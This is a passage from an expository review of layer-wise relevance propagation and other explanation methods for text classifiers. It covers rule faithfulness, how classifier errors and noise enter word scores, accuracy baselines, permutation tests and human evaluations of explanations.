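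The test assumes that a model that chooses the right verb form did so because of the subject. Arras and colleagues made this assumption more plausible by using only sentences that the model got right, but a model could sometimes get the verb right from another noun with the same grammatical number. A faithful method would then score lower for giving relevance to the noun the model used.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by comparing the scores with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and measures how much the model's output changes. Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every token, so a method that gave the same results in a single backward pass would be very useful.

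They begin with a product of three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If the computer multiplies 2 and 3 first, the final scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. In either order, setting any one input to zero lowers the result by 24. The scores of the first and last inputs thus depend on the order of multiplication, even though the order doesn't change the function.

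You et al. found the same problem in a small attention network without softmax, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They computed its output in two mathematically equivalent ways that differed only in the order of operations, and the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax prevents this reordering, so the experiment shows a weakness of the rule but not how much it matters in practice.

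They then compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT, a transformer they had trained to classify film reviews. They used single sentences from the SST dataset and whole reviews from IMDB. The deletion result in the table is the difference between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, and a larger difference is better.

| | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion result | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion result |
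|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On single sentences, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. Switching individual layers of BERT from AttnLRP to CP-LRP helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. conclude that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error. On whole reviews, though, the two rules hardly differed, and neither agreed well with leave-one-out.

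The deletion results make it doubtful that leave-one-out is the right standard. On whole reviews, both LRP rules did about twice as well as leave-one-out, probably because of repetition. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", deleting either one changes little because the other remains, so leave-one-out gives both a low score. LRP can give both a high score, and deleting them together has a large effect. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore does not prove that the LRP scores are wrong. The product of three inputs is better evidence against AttnLRP, because the scores should not depend on the order of multiplication under any definition of relevance.

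### Rules that ignore the later layers

A propagation rule can give two classes the same explanation, apart from scale, even when their output weights differ. This is a more serious failure than dividing credit somewhat unfairly. Suppose the miniature network has a second class with output weights 1 and −4, which give it a score of 3 − 2 = 1. The proportional rule gives "orbit" 3 and "the" −2 for this class, quite unlike the 6 and −0.5 for the first. The rule that follows only positive contributions gives all the credit to "orbit" for both classes, so its two explanations differ only in scale.

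Sixt and colleagues showed that this gets worse with depth. If a rule passes on only positive shares, every layer takes averages of the layer above, and repeated averaging removes differences. Suppose one neuron passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the left neuron below and 30 per cent to the right, while its neighbour passes on 40 and 60 per cent. After one layer, the left neuron's share of the total is 70 per cent if all the relevance started at the first neuron and 40 per cent if it started at the second. After five such layers, the shares are 57.2 and 57.0 per cent, so it hardly matters where the relevance started. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long chain of such layers always ends in a fixed pattern.

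They tested this on image classifiers. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule marked almost the same areas as relevant for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They also used a check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output, and compares the explanations before and after. With several versions of LRP, the explanations stayed nearly the same even though the network's decisions no longer made sense. Rules that also pass on some negative relevance had the same fault at the usual settings.

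The proportional rule, which Arras and colleagues used for their text networks, did not have this problem, so the finding does not undermine their newsgroup scores. It does affect anyone who takes a rule from image recognition, where the positive-only versions are popular, and applies it to text.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped introduce LRP, criticise the randomisation check in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They point out that random noise would do excellently on the check, because it changes completely every time. On 1,000 images, several versions of LRP did poorly on the randomisation check but clearly beat gradient methods when the researchers covered the most relevant parts of an image with blurred patches.

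They also argue that a faithful explanation should stay partly the same. If the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, do not respond to some part of the input, that part remains irrelevant however the higher layers change. Many networks also have connections that carry a signal unchanged past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in such a network, the class scores before and after were still strongly correlated, so similar explanations were to be expected.

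Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's weights should change its explanations, but they object to ranking methods by the amount of change. This objection is convincing, though it does not address Sixt and colleagues' other findings. The cat and dog comparison keeps the network the same and changes only the class being explained, and the proof about repeated averaging does not involve random weights.

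This matters for the accuracy condition because the last layer determines the predicted class. If a rule ignores that layer, its scores cannot show whether the layer was trained successfully. A newsgroup classifier with a random output layer would get about 5 per cent of the posts right, yet under such a rule its word scores could look as sensible as those of a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy. Even if the classifier were highly accurate, the rule might produce much the same list of words for medicine as for space.

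*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such results differently, as representations of the input information that the network used, not as scores of the individual inputs. If this is right, they may still be useful as pictures, but adding them up over many documents to rank words would make little sense.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of explanation methods to choices that researchers do not report, such as modified propagation rules. Anyone who publishes a word list from a network should therefore name the rule used for each type of layer. The worst fault is a rule whose scores barely depend on the layers that distinguish the classes. A quick test is to score the words of the same documents for a second class. The rule has this fault if each word's share of the relevance stays nearly the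 same.

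## How a classifier's errors enter its word scores

The accuracy condition covers cases where LRP correctly shows what the classifier does but the classifier is wrong. These cases are easiest to follow in a linear classifier, where LRP adds no error.

### From a wrong weight to a wrong score

Suppose someone could train the same kind of classifier on an unlimited supply of correctly labelled documents from the collection of interest. The weights it would then learn are the ideal weights. Leaving the bias aside,

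error in a word's score = (learned weight − ideal weight) × the word's value

In the earlier three-word post, "orbit" had a weight of 1.5 and a value of 0.3, which gave a score of 0.45. If the ideal weight is 1.2, the score should have been 0.36. The weight is 0.3 too high, and multiplying that by the value of 0.3 gives the score's error of 0.09. A class word list multiplies the same weight error by the word's total value in the class. With a total of 60, "orbit" gets 90 instead of 72. The weight is 25 per cent too high, so both scores are too high by the same percentage.

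Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, split the expected error of a model's interpretation into variance and bias. Variance comes from the random choice of training set and shrinks as the set grows. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many training sets of the same size, and more documents may not remove it.

### Which weights are least certain

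The variance has an exact formula if the weights come from least squares, a training method that minimises the squared differences between the class scores and the labels (1 for documents in the class, 0 for the rest). The standard result is

variance of a weight = σ² / (n × v × (1 − R²)),

where n is the number of training documents, v is the variance of the word's value across them, and σ² is the variance in the labels that the words cannot explain. R² is the share of the word's variation that the other words predict. The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the learned weight and the ideal one.

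A rare word has a small v, so its weight is uncertain. The table assumes 10,000 documents and a σ of 0.5, with a word coded as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. It also assumes that the other words do not predict whether this word appears and that half of the documents containing it belong to the class.

| Documents with the word | Standard error of the weight | Typical error in the summed score |
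|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Ranking words by weight therefore brings chance findings among rare words to the top, while ranking by summed relevance favours those among common words.

Words that occur together have a high R². If the other words predict 99 per cent of a word's variation, its standard error is ten times as large as in the table. If "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together, R² is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The documents then determine only the sum of the two weights, because every way of splitting that sum gives the same predictions.

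Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, found both kinds of bad list without using a classifier. They looked for words that distinguished Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion. When they ranked words by the difference in the parties' rates of use, "to" came near the top for Democrats and "the" for Republicans. When they used log-odds ratios, which compare the two rates as a proportion, obscure words such as "bankruptcy" dominated the list. That word was linked to abortion because a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to stop clinic protesters from using bankruptcy to avoid fines, but it was a poor summary of the debate.

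To fix this, they divided each word's log-odds ratio by its standard error, which gives a z-score. If both parties speak the same number of words, a word used four times by one party and once by the other has a log-odds ratio of about 1.39, and so does a word used 400 times by one and 100 times by the other. The variance is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the two counts, so the z-score is 1.2 for the rarer word and 12.4 for the more common one. Ranking words by z-score gave a much better list, with "women" and "right" for Democrats and "baby" for Republicans, although "the" and "of" still ranked too high.

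The same correction works for a linear classifier. Multiplying a word's weight by its total value gives its summed relevance and multiplies the standard error by the same amount, so the weight and the summed relevance have the same z-score.

However, the least-squares formula needs more documents than words, and text collections often have fewer. The newsgroup classifier of Arras and colleagues had about six times as many words as training documents. Training methods such as the SVM handle this by penalising large weights. In least squares, a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights multiplies the weight of a word unrelated to the others by S/(S + λ), where S is n × v. If λ is 10, the word in 5,000 documents keeps 99.6 per cent of its weight and the word in four documents keeps 29 per cent. The penalty therefore reduces the variance of rare words' weights but biases them towards zero,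 and dividing a weight by its standard error does not remove this bias.

### Poor fit, wrong labels and the wrong texts

A classifier underfits if it is too simple for the task. A linear classifier on single words has only one weight for "good", whether the review says "good" or "not good". That weight is a compromise between the two uses, so "good" may rank too low or drop off the list of top-scoring words. More training documents would not help, because even the best single weight is a compromise.

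Overfitting has the opposite effect on the list, because words that have nothing to do with the class get large weights.

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, simulated both faults. They generated a target from the formula X₁² + X₂ − 5X₁X₂ plus random noise, and added a third input that had no effect on the target. They fitted three models and plotted how each model's average prediction changed with each input. Because they knew the formula, they could compare these curves with the true ones.

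| Model | Training error | Test error | Estimated curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | high | high | straight, even where the true curve bends |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | low | much higher | noisy, especially at the ends |
| SVM with a non-linear kernel | low | low | closest to the true curves |

The model that predicted new data best also described the data best, as the accuracy condition would suggest. However, this was a single simulation with three inputs, and a text classifier has thousands.

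In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) deliberately overfitted text classifiers by training convolutional networks with 30 filters on only 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews. For each filter, they made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most, which in this kind of network is equivalent to applying LRP to the filter's output. Crowd workers rated how well each cloud fitted the class that the filter supported. Switching off the ten worst-rated filters slightly improved the restaurant classifier on new reviews. It made the product classifier slightly worse, which suggests that even that classifier's worst-rated filters had learned something useful.

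The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the mistakes are random. If 10 per cent of the labels in a two-class task are flipped at random, least-squares weights shrink on average to 80 per cent of their size (1 − 2 × 0.1). All words lose the same proportion, so their ranking changes only through chance errors, which now have more effect. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) flipped 10 per cent of the training labels for a network that tells birds from dogs. Its test accuracy was 88 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for a network trained on correct labels. The two networks' explanations of the mislabelled images were very similar, scoring between 0.73 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical.

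Systematic labelling mistakes are worse than random ones. If annotators put every post that mentions NASA under politics, the classifier learns a large weight for "NASA" in the politics class, and the word appears on the politics list. If the same annotators labelled the test documents, predictions that repeat their mistake count as correct, and test accuracy stays high.

Finally, the training texts may differ from the texts that the reader wants to learn about. For example, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, trained an SVM on 20 Newsgroups to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, then tested it on 1,638 web pages about the same subjects. It also trained a second SVM on posts stripped of many of the words that do not carry over to other texts, such as authors' names and words in the message headers.

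| Training posts | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 57.3 |
| Cleaned | 88.6 | 69.0 |

Random guessing would classify 50 per cent of the web pages correctly. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained their networks on the same two newsgroups, and names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider were prominent in the word clouds for atheism. A large weight for "Keith" is correct for posts in the newsgroup but not for writing about atheism in general. Training on more posts from the same newsgroup would only reinforce that weight.

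### Noise that looks like a finding

Suppose someone divides 20 documents at random into two groups of ten. The documents draw on a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and each word has a 0.1 probability of appearing in any given document. A document's group does not depend on the words it contains.

The probability that a word occurs in at least four of the first ten documents is 0.0128, and the probability that it occurs in none of the other ten is 0.349. The product is 0.0045, so about 4.5 of the 1,000 words should meet both conditions, and there is a 99 per cent chance of at least one such word. The expected number is also 4.5 for words that occur in at least four of the second ten documents and none of the first ten.

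A simple linear classifier could weight each word by the share of documents containing it in the first group minus the share in the second. With ten documents in each group, a word in four documents of the first group and none of the second gets a weight of 0.4. Its relevance summed over those four documents is 1.6, which puts it near the top of the list. A word that occurs in one document of each group gets zero for both.

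This classifier fits its training documents almost perfectly. Each document contains about 100 words, and including it in the training set moves the weight of each of those words by 0.1 towards its group. That adds about 10 points to the document's score in favour of the right group, while the other 19 documents usually shift the score by less than three. A new document doesn't get those 10 points, so only the random part of the score is left and the test accuracy is 50 per cent. The word list looks the same as one based on real differences, and a reader who saw it without the test accuracy could easily invent an explanation for how the two groups differ.

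Testing one word at a time would not reveal the problem. If a word occurs in four of the 20 documents, the probability that all four are in the first group is only 4.3 per cent, which many researchers would accept as significant. But among 1,000 words, some will pass the test by chance. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of words, which lowers it from 5 to 0.005 per cent. With 20 documents, a word can then pass only if it occurs in all ten documents of one group and none of the other.

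*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous case of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions, because they had deliberately left out the correction. The paper repeats the experiment on a BERT network with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of the network's internal activity correlated with the sentiment labels at the 5 per cent significance level. A correction would remove these findings too.

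Research on political speech has a related problem. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) showed in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* that standard measures of how differently two groups choose among many options, such as the words in congressional speeches, are severely biased in finite samples. The two random groups in the example above likewise seem to use different words although they do not.

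Another simulation by Molnar and colleagues shows what an explanation method does with a model like this. They trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict a random number from 20 other random numbers. The target was independent of all 20 inputs, so the best possible model would always have predicted the target's average. With little training data, the model overfitted and used the inputs anyway.

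Molnar and colleagues then measured the importance of each input in two ways. SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs, gave importance to every input the model used. Permutation importance, which measures how much the model's error rises when one input's values are shuffled in the test data, found none of the 20 inputs relevant, because the model predicted no better with the real values than with shuffled ones. Both results are correct, because SHAP showed which inputs the model used and permutation importance showed that none of them helped to predict new data. LRP, like SHAP, shows what the model used, so its scores alone cannot reveal that a classifier has learned only noise.

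*Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports a similar result on medical data. In a diabetes dataset transformed so that age no longer correlated with the disease, SHAP and LIME still gave age some importance. This is weaker evidence than the simulation with random numbers, because age could still help to predict diabetes in combination with other inputs.

### Low accuracy with sound scores

Unlike in the cases so far, a classifier with low accuracy can still give reliable word scores, because some classes are hard to predict however good the classifier is. Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents, and a word's presence raises the probability of a class from 0.4 to 0.6.

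| | Documents | In the class |
|---|---|---|
| With the word | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Without the word | 5,000 | 2,000 |

If no other word helps, the best classifier assigns a document to the class whenever the word is present. It gets 60 per cent right, only ten points better than guessing. A least-squares classifier gives the word a weight of 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.01, so the weight is 20 standard errors from zero. The word's relevance score is small but can be trusted, because the word is more common in the class. With 20 documents in the same proportions, accuracy on them would still be 60 per cent, but the standard error would be 0.22 and the weight could easily be due to chance.

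Freiesleben and colleagues used a linear model to predict Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades from their grades in Portuguese. Its mean squared error was 16, so it was typically off by about four points on a 20-point scale. A neural network with more information about the pupils reduced the error to 8.9. Yet in the linear model, each extra point in Portuguese was associated with an extra 0.77 points in mathematics, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. The association is well established even though the predictions are poor. Freiesleben and colleagues write that such a model must be "highly predictive" to support conclusions about the world, but their own example suggests that this requirement is too strict.

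The accuracy condition is therefore better split into two requirements. The classifier should come close to the best accuracy achievable on these texts, and its weights should be reasonably certain. The 60 per cent classifier meets both. If another classifier could reach 90 per cent on the same documents, a 60 per cent classifier would be missing most of what distinguishes the class, even if its weights were certain. A classifier may also predict as well as possible and still have uncertain weights for words like "Hong" and "Kong".

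Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy for a real text collection. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses how far one can infer it from failure, using the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict people's life outcomes and all did poorly. When many teams using very different methods fail, the outcomes may be hard to predict from the data, but the failure could also be due to the training set, which was small for the number of inputs, or to errors or gaps in the data. Someone with a text collection can likewise compare several kinds of classifier. If they all reach about the same accuracy, that is some evidence that it is the best achievable.

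The most direct experiment on accuracy and explanations is in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (Liu and Udell, 2020), which used 25 datasets, mostly tables of measurements or survey answers rather than texts. Liu and Udell lowered their models' accuracy by training them on less data, repeated each experiment 200 times on resampled data and compared the resulting rankings of the inputs. The rankings agreed better with one another as accuracy rose. However, less training data also makes the weights less certain, so the experiment cannot show whether low accuracy does any harm when data are plentiful.

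Their second measure, trueness, was how often a method produced its own most common top three inputs. They did not know the true ranking, so they used this measure as an upper limit on how often the top three could be right. A method that made the same mistake every time would get a perfect score.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) used five kinds of model to predict how well groups do in a game where players can pay to punish those who contribute too little. Like Horn and colleagues, it cautions that interpreting a poorly performing model "may not be of practical value". Yet communication between players was the most important input in all five models, and the other effects generally had the same direction across models. Less accurate models may therefore be good enough to identify the strongest effects but unreliable for ranking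 the weaker ones.

Monroe and colleagues go further and object to using a classifier to find partisan words at all. A classifier predicts a senator's party from the words, but everyone already knows the party, and the party influences the words. They therefore model how often each party uses a word. On this view, what matters is whether the difference in use is larger than chance would produce, not how well the words predict the party.

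### Finding out what is wrong with a classifier

Someone repairing a poor classifier looks for the errors in its weights. Freiesleben and colleagues call this a model audit, and they advise scientists to audit and improve a model several times before drawing conclusions from it. The same word list can be used first to find faults and then, after repairs, to describe the class.

Word scores have helped people choose between classifiers and improve them. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, crowd workers saw explanations from the two religion classifiers and judged which would do better in the real world. Most chose the one trained on cleaned posts, although the other had higher test accuracy on newsgroup posts. In a second experiment, workers deleted words they thought irrelevant from the worse classifier's training data. After three rounds of less than four minutes each, the retrained classifiers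 did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues repaired their religion networks in a similar way, using crowd workers' answers about the word clouds to decide which filters to switch off. They switched off about 14 of the 30. Performance is reported here as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and misses.

| | Before | After |
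|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |

The networks lost a little on the posts because names like Keith do help there, and gained more on the web pages.

The method worked less well on a classifier for abusive language that was biased against texts about women. Switching off the filters that the workers rejected made the bias worse. Many of the remaining filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers had kept them because the phrases were abusive. One annotator then removed every filter that involved gendered words, which reduced the bias on most measures but lowered the F1 score by up to 4 per cent.

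Relevance scores reveal some of a classifier's faults but not others. When Adebayo and colleagues placed all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of bamboo, every method they tested, including two versions of LRP, marked the background as relevant. But when they flipped labels, the explanations hardly changed, which suggests that relevance scores are a poor way to find mislabelled training examples.

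People may also fail to act on what the scores show. Adebayo and colleagues showed 54 people the predictions of several dog-breed classifiers, with explanations from three gradient-based methods, and asked whether they would recommend each classifier for sale. When a classifier relied on the background, most participants noticed that the explanations highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected other faulty classifiers more firmly, mainly because they saw that the predicted breeds were wrong.

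In most of these tests, the researchers knew the fault in advance. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that discovering an unknown fault is harder than confirming a suspected one. Crowd workers could reject "Keith" because they knew that atheism has nothing to do with people called Keith. Someone exploring an unfamiliar collection often lacks such knowledge.

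## Testing whether a classifier is accurate enough

Horn and colleagues ask for a "fairly accurate" classifier but do not set a threshold. No single percentage would suit every collection. An accuracy of 60 per cent is twelve times what guessing achieves on the twenty newsgroups, but only slightly better than guessing between two classes of equal size. Anyone using a class word list therefore needs to compare the classifier's accuracy with what a classifier that ignores the text would achieve on the same documents.

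### The margin of error

Molnar and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy on unseen documents by setting aside part of the collection if it is large, or by using cross-validation if it is small. Ten-fold cross-validation divides the documents into ten parts, trains ten classifiers, each on a different nine parts, and tests each one on the remaining part.

Someone who tries many settings and keeps the best classifier needs to test it on a further set of unseen documents, because its score is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 classifiers all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard error of 2 points. The highest measured accuracy will be nearly 84 per cent on average.

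Even a single measured accuracy is only an estimate. For an accuracy p measured on n documents,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n),

and the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

| Test documents | Labelled correctly | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 80% | 69 to 91% |
| 500 | 400 | 80% | 76 to 84% |
| 7,532 (20 Newsgroups) | 6,033 | 80.1% | 79.2 to 81.0% |

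The formula is valid only if the documents are independent. Paragraphs from the same article resemble one another, so an accuracy estimate from 500 paragraphs in 50 articles is more uncertain than the table shows.

### Guessing the largest class

Suppose a company wants to know which words are typical of complaints. Its test set of 1,000 messages contains 950 routine enquiries and 50 complaints. A classifier that labels every message as routine is 95 per cent accurate.

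Such a classifier may have a large bias towards "routine" and small, accidental word weights that never change the outcome. LRP can still rank the words by their relevance for complaints, but none of them has ever helped the classifier to recognise one. A second classifier with a lower accuracy would be a much better source of words:

| | Always "routine" | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints recognised | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
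| Routine messages recognised | 950 of 950 | 900 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 94% |
| F1 for complaints | 0 | 0.57 |

F1 combines two rates, recall and precision. Recall is the share of complaints that the classifier finds, here 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of the texts it flags as complaints that really are complaints, here 40 out of 90, or 44 per cent. F1 is twice the product of the two rates divided by their sum.

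The score that guessing can reach depends on the measure. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) looks for the best score that a classifier can get without reading the input. For any fixed order of the test documents, some sequence of labels would be perfect by luck, so the paper averages the score over random orders. In the example, a classifier that ignores the input gets its best accuracy by calling everything routine. It gets its best F1 by calling everything a complaint, which gives a recall of 100 per cent, a precision of 5 per cent and an F1 of about 0.10, far below the second classifier's 0.57.

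Researchers can easily compare a score with the wrong guessing level. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, used four language models to distinguish 800 genuine hotel reviews from 800 that crowd workers had made up. Without hints, the models had an average F1 of 0.48, which Qu and colleagues call no better than random guessing. But the models' accuracies ranged from 55 to 67 per cent, and even the lowest is about four standard errors above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their F1 was low because they labelled too few reviews as fake, finding only 19 to 48 per cent of the fake ones.

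### Accuracy in each class

A classifier that gets every document right in nine equally large classes and every document wrong in the tenth has an accuracy of 90 per cent, but its word list for the tenth class is worthless. The 89.8 per cent accuracy that Horn and colleagues report for five types of paragraph could also hide a weak class. If the five types were equally common, accuracy on one of them could be as low as 49 per cent.

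Qu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on tf-idf values from the Chicago reviews and tested it on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. It labelled 74 per cent correctly, with a confidence interval from 70 to 78. It recognised 212 of the 240 genuine reviews but only 143 of the 240 fakes, as calculated from the reported precision and recall.

A classifier can have low recall even when its weights are good. With two classes, a linear classifier can use the same word weights for both, with opposite signs, so changing the bias makes it call more or fewer reviews fake without changing any word's weight. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the bias, which shifts all "fake" scores equally. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake review gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so it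 is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. With many classes, each class usually has its own weights, and a poor AUROC for one class is a good reason to distrust that class's list.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

A more general method is to measure the guessing level. The researcher shuffles the labels among the documents, trains a new classifier in the same way and records its test accuracy, then repeats this perhaps 100 times. Shuffling breaks any connection between the words and the classes, so these accuracies show how well the procedure does when there is nothing to learn.

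*Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) describes this as a test of the hypothesis that documents and labels are independent, which it rejects if the p-value is below 0.05. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) defines the p-value as the share of runs with shuffled labels that do better than the run with the real labels.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies the test to classifiers that diagnose dementia from electrical recordings of the brain. Each row of the table gives one classifier's result from 100 shuffles.

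| Task | AUROC with real labels | Average with shuffled labels | Standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 0.836 | 0.503 | 0.073 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia | 0.670 | 0.517 | 0.106 | 0.0990 |

In the first task, no shuffled run did as well as the real one. The p-value is 1/101 rather than zero because the calculation also counts the real run. In the second task, about one shuffled run in ten matched the real result. With so few patients, an AUROC of 0.67 could be due to chance, even though it looks clearly better than 0.5.

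Word lists made from the shuffled classifiers are a useful check on the real list. Noise can put convincing words at the top of a list, and the shuffled lists show how high such words can score. If the top word on the real list has a summed relevance of 1.6 and the top words on the shuffled lists usually reach 1.5, the real word's score is weak evidence that it reflects more than noise.

The researcher has to shuffle labels across the right units. In the cancer papers of Horn and colleagues, a classifier might classify test paragraphs correctly by recognising articles it saw in training. If the researcher shuffles the labels of whole articles, recognising the article still helps, so the shuffled runs would score well above guessing and expose the problem. If the researcher shuffles the labels of individual paragraphs, it no longer helps in the shuffled runs, and the real result looks better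 than it should. The EEG protocol shuffled the labels of participants for this reason or a similar one, but it warns that the test does not detect every leak or confounder.

A classifier can also pass the test with accuracy barely above chance. With 100,000 test documents in two equal classes, 51 per cent would be more than enough. The test can therefore rule out a list made of noise, but not one from a classifier that has missed most of the differences between the classes.

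### Texts from another source

A held-out part of the same collection usually has the same peculiarities as the training documents. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that average accuracy therefore overestimates how well a model will do on documents from other sources. The classifier trained on newsgroup posts about religion, for instance, did much worse on web pages.

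The hotel classifier's F1 fell from 0.88 on Chicago reviews to 0.70 on reviews from the other cities. "Chicago" was one of its strongest signs of a fake, apparently because people who invent reviews tend to give the hotel's full name. When Qu and colleagues trained a classifier on the other three cities, the names of those cities were among the strongest signs. So "Chicago" was a real sign of a fake among reviews of Chicago hotels. The drop in F1 matters to someone looking for words typical of fake hotel reviews in general, but held-out Chicago reviews are a sufficient test for someone who only wants to describe the Chicago collection.

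### Judging a classifier by its words

All these tests need labelled documents, which would be unnecessary if people could recognise a poor classifier from the words it relies on. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) reports the most direct experiment on this question.

They trained a good and a poor convolutional network on each of two collections. One contained positive and negative Amazon reviews, and the other contained computer science, mathematics and physics abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. The good networks had a macro-F1, the average F1 over all classes, of 0.90 on Amazon and 0.94 on arXiv. The poor Amazon network went through the training data once instead of eight times and reached 0.81. The poor arXiv network trained on only one speciality from each field, such as quantum physics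 for physics, and reached 0.85.

Participants saw a text that both networks had classified the same way, with each network's three most relevant pieces of text highlighted. They had to say which network was more reasonable. A correct choice scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, a wrong choice scored −1 or −0.5, and no preference scored 0.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 100 texts from each collection, half of which both networks had misclassified. Across this task and two others, 367 crowd workers judged the Amazon reviews, and 121 graduates and postgraduate students in relevant subjects judged the abstracts. Each question received three answers for the reviews and one for the abstracts.

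They compared nine explanation methods. One highlighted random words, and another highlighted random groups of two to four neighbouring words. LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, each had a version for single words and one for word groups. The other three were LIME, a gradient method called Grad-CAM-Text, and decision trees trained to imitate the network. The table gives average scores for six of the nine methods.

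| Method | Amazon, both right | Amazon, both wrong | arXiv, both right | arXiv, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, single words | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| LRP, word groups | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| DeepLIFT, word groups | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| LIME | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Random words | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.17 |

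On the Amazon reviews, no method was clearly better than random highlighting, and the workers hardly agreed with one another. On the abstracts, LRP with word groups did best when both networks were right, but its score of 0.24 is modest. If all participants had been confident, that score would mean 62 correct choices in 100. It also comes from only 50 answers, so its standard error could be as high as 0.14. When both networks were wrong, the highlights did not help at all.

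Some participants reacted to things unrelated to accuracy. They preferred the network with more highlighted text, which put the decision trees at a disadvantage because the better network's tree often produced fewer fragments. They also marked down fragments that ran across the end of a sentence.

The poor networks were still fairly good, so the experiment does not show whether people would notice a really bad one. The kind of fault probably matters as well. Crowd workers did recognise the worse of the two religion classifiers, but it relied on authors' names and header words, which are obviously irrelevant. An undertrained network may rely on the same sort of words as a good one but weight them badly.

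Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest this use of explanations for people who have no labelled documents to test a model on. Their evidence suggests that such people would do better to label some. If a classifier is right on 80 per cent of 200 randomly chosen documents, the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 74 to 86 per cent, which is usually narrow enough to tell a useful classifier from a useless one.

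### When a single prediction is wrong

Test accuracy is an average over many documents. A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy mislabels one document in twenty, and someone reading the highlighted words in one document doesn't know whether the classifier mislabelled it.

In the second task, participants saw only the three most relevant pieces of text from a document that the good network had classified with more than 90 per cent confidence, and guessed the document's class. An explanation scored well if their guess matched the network's classification, even if the network was wrong.

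| Method | Amazon, right | Amazon, wrong | arXiv, right | arXiv, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, single words | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| LRP, word groups | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
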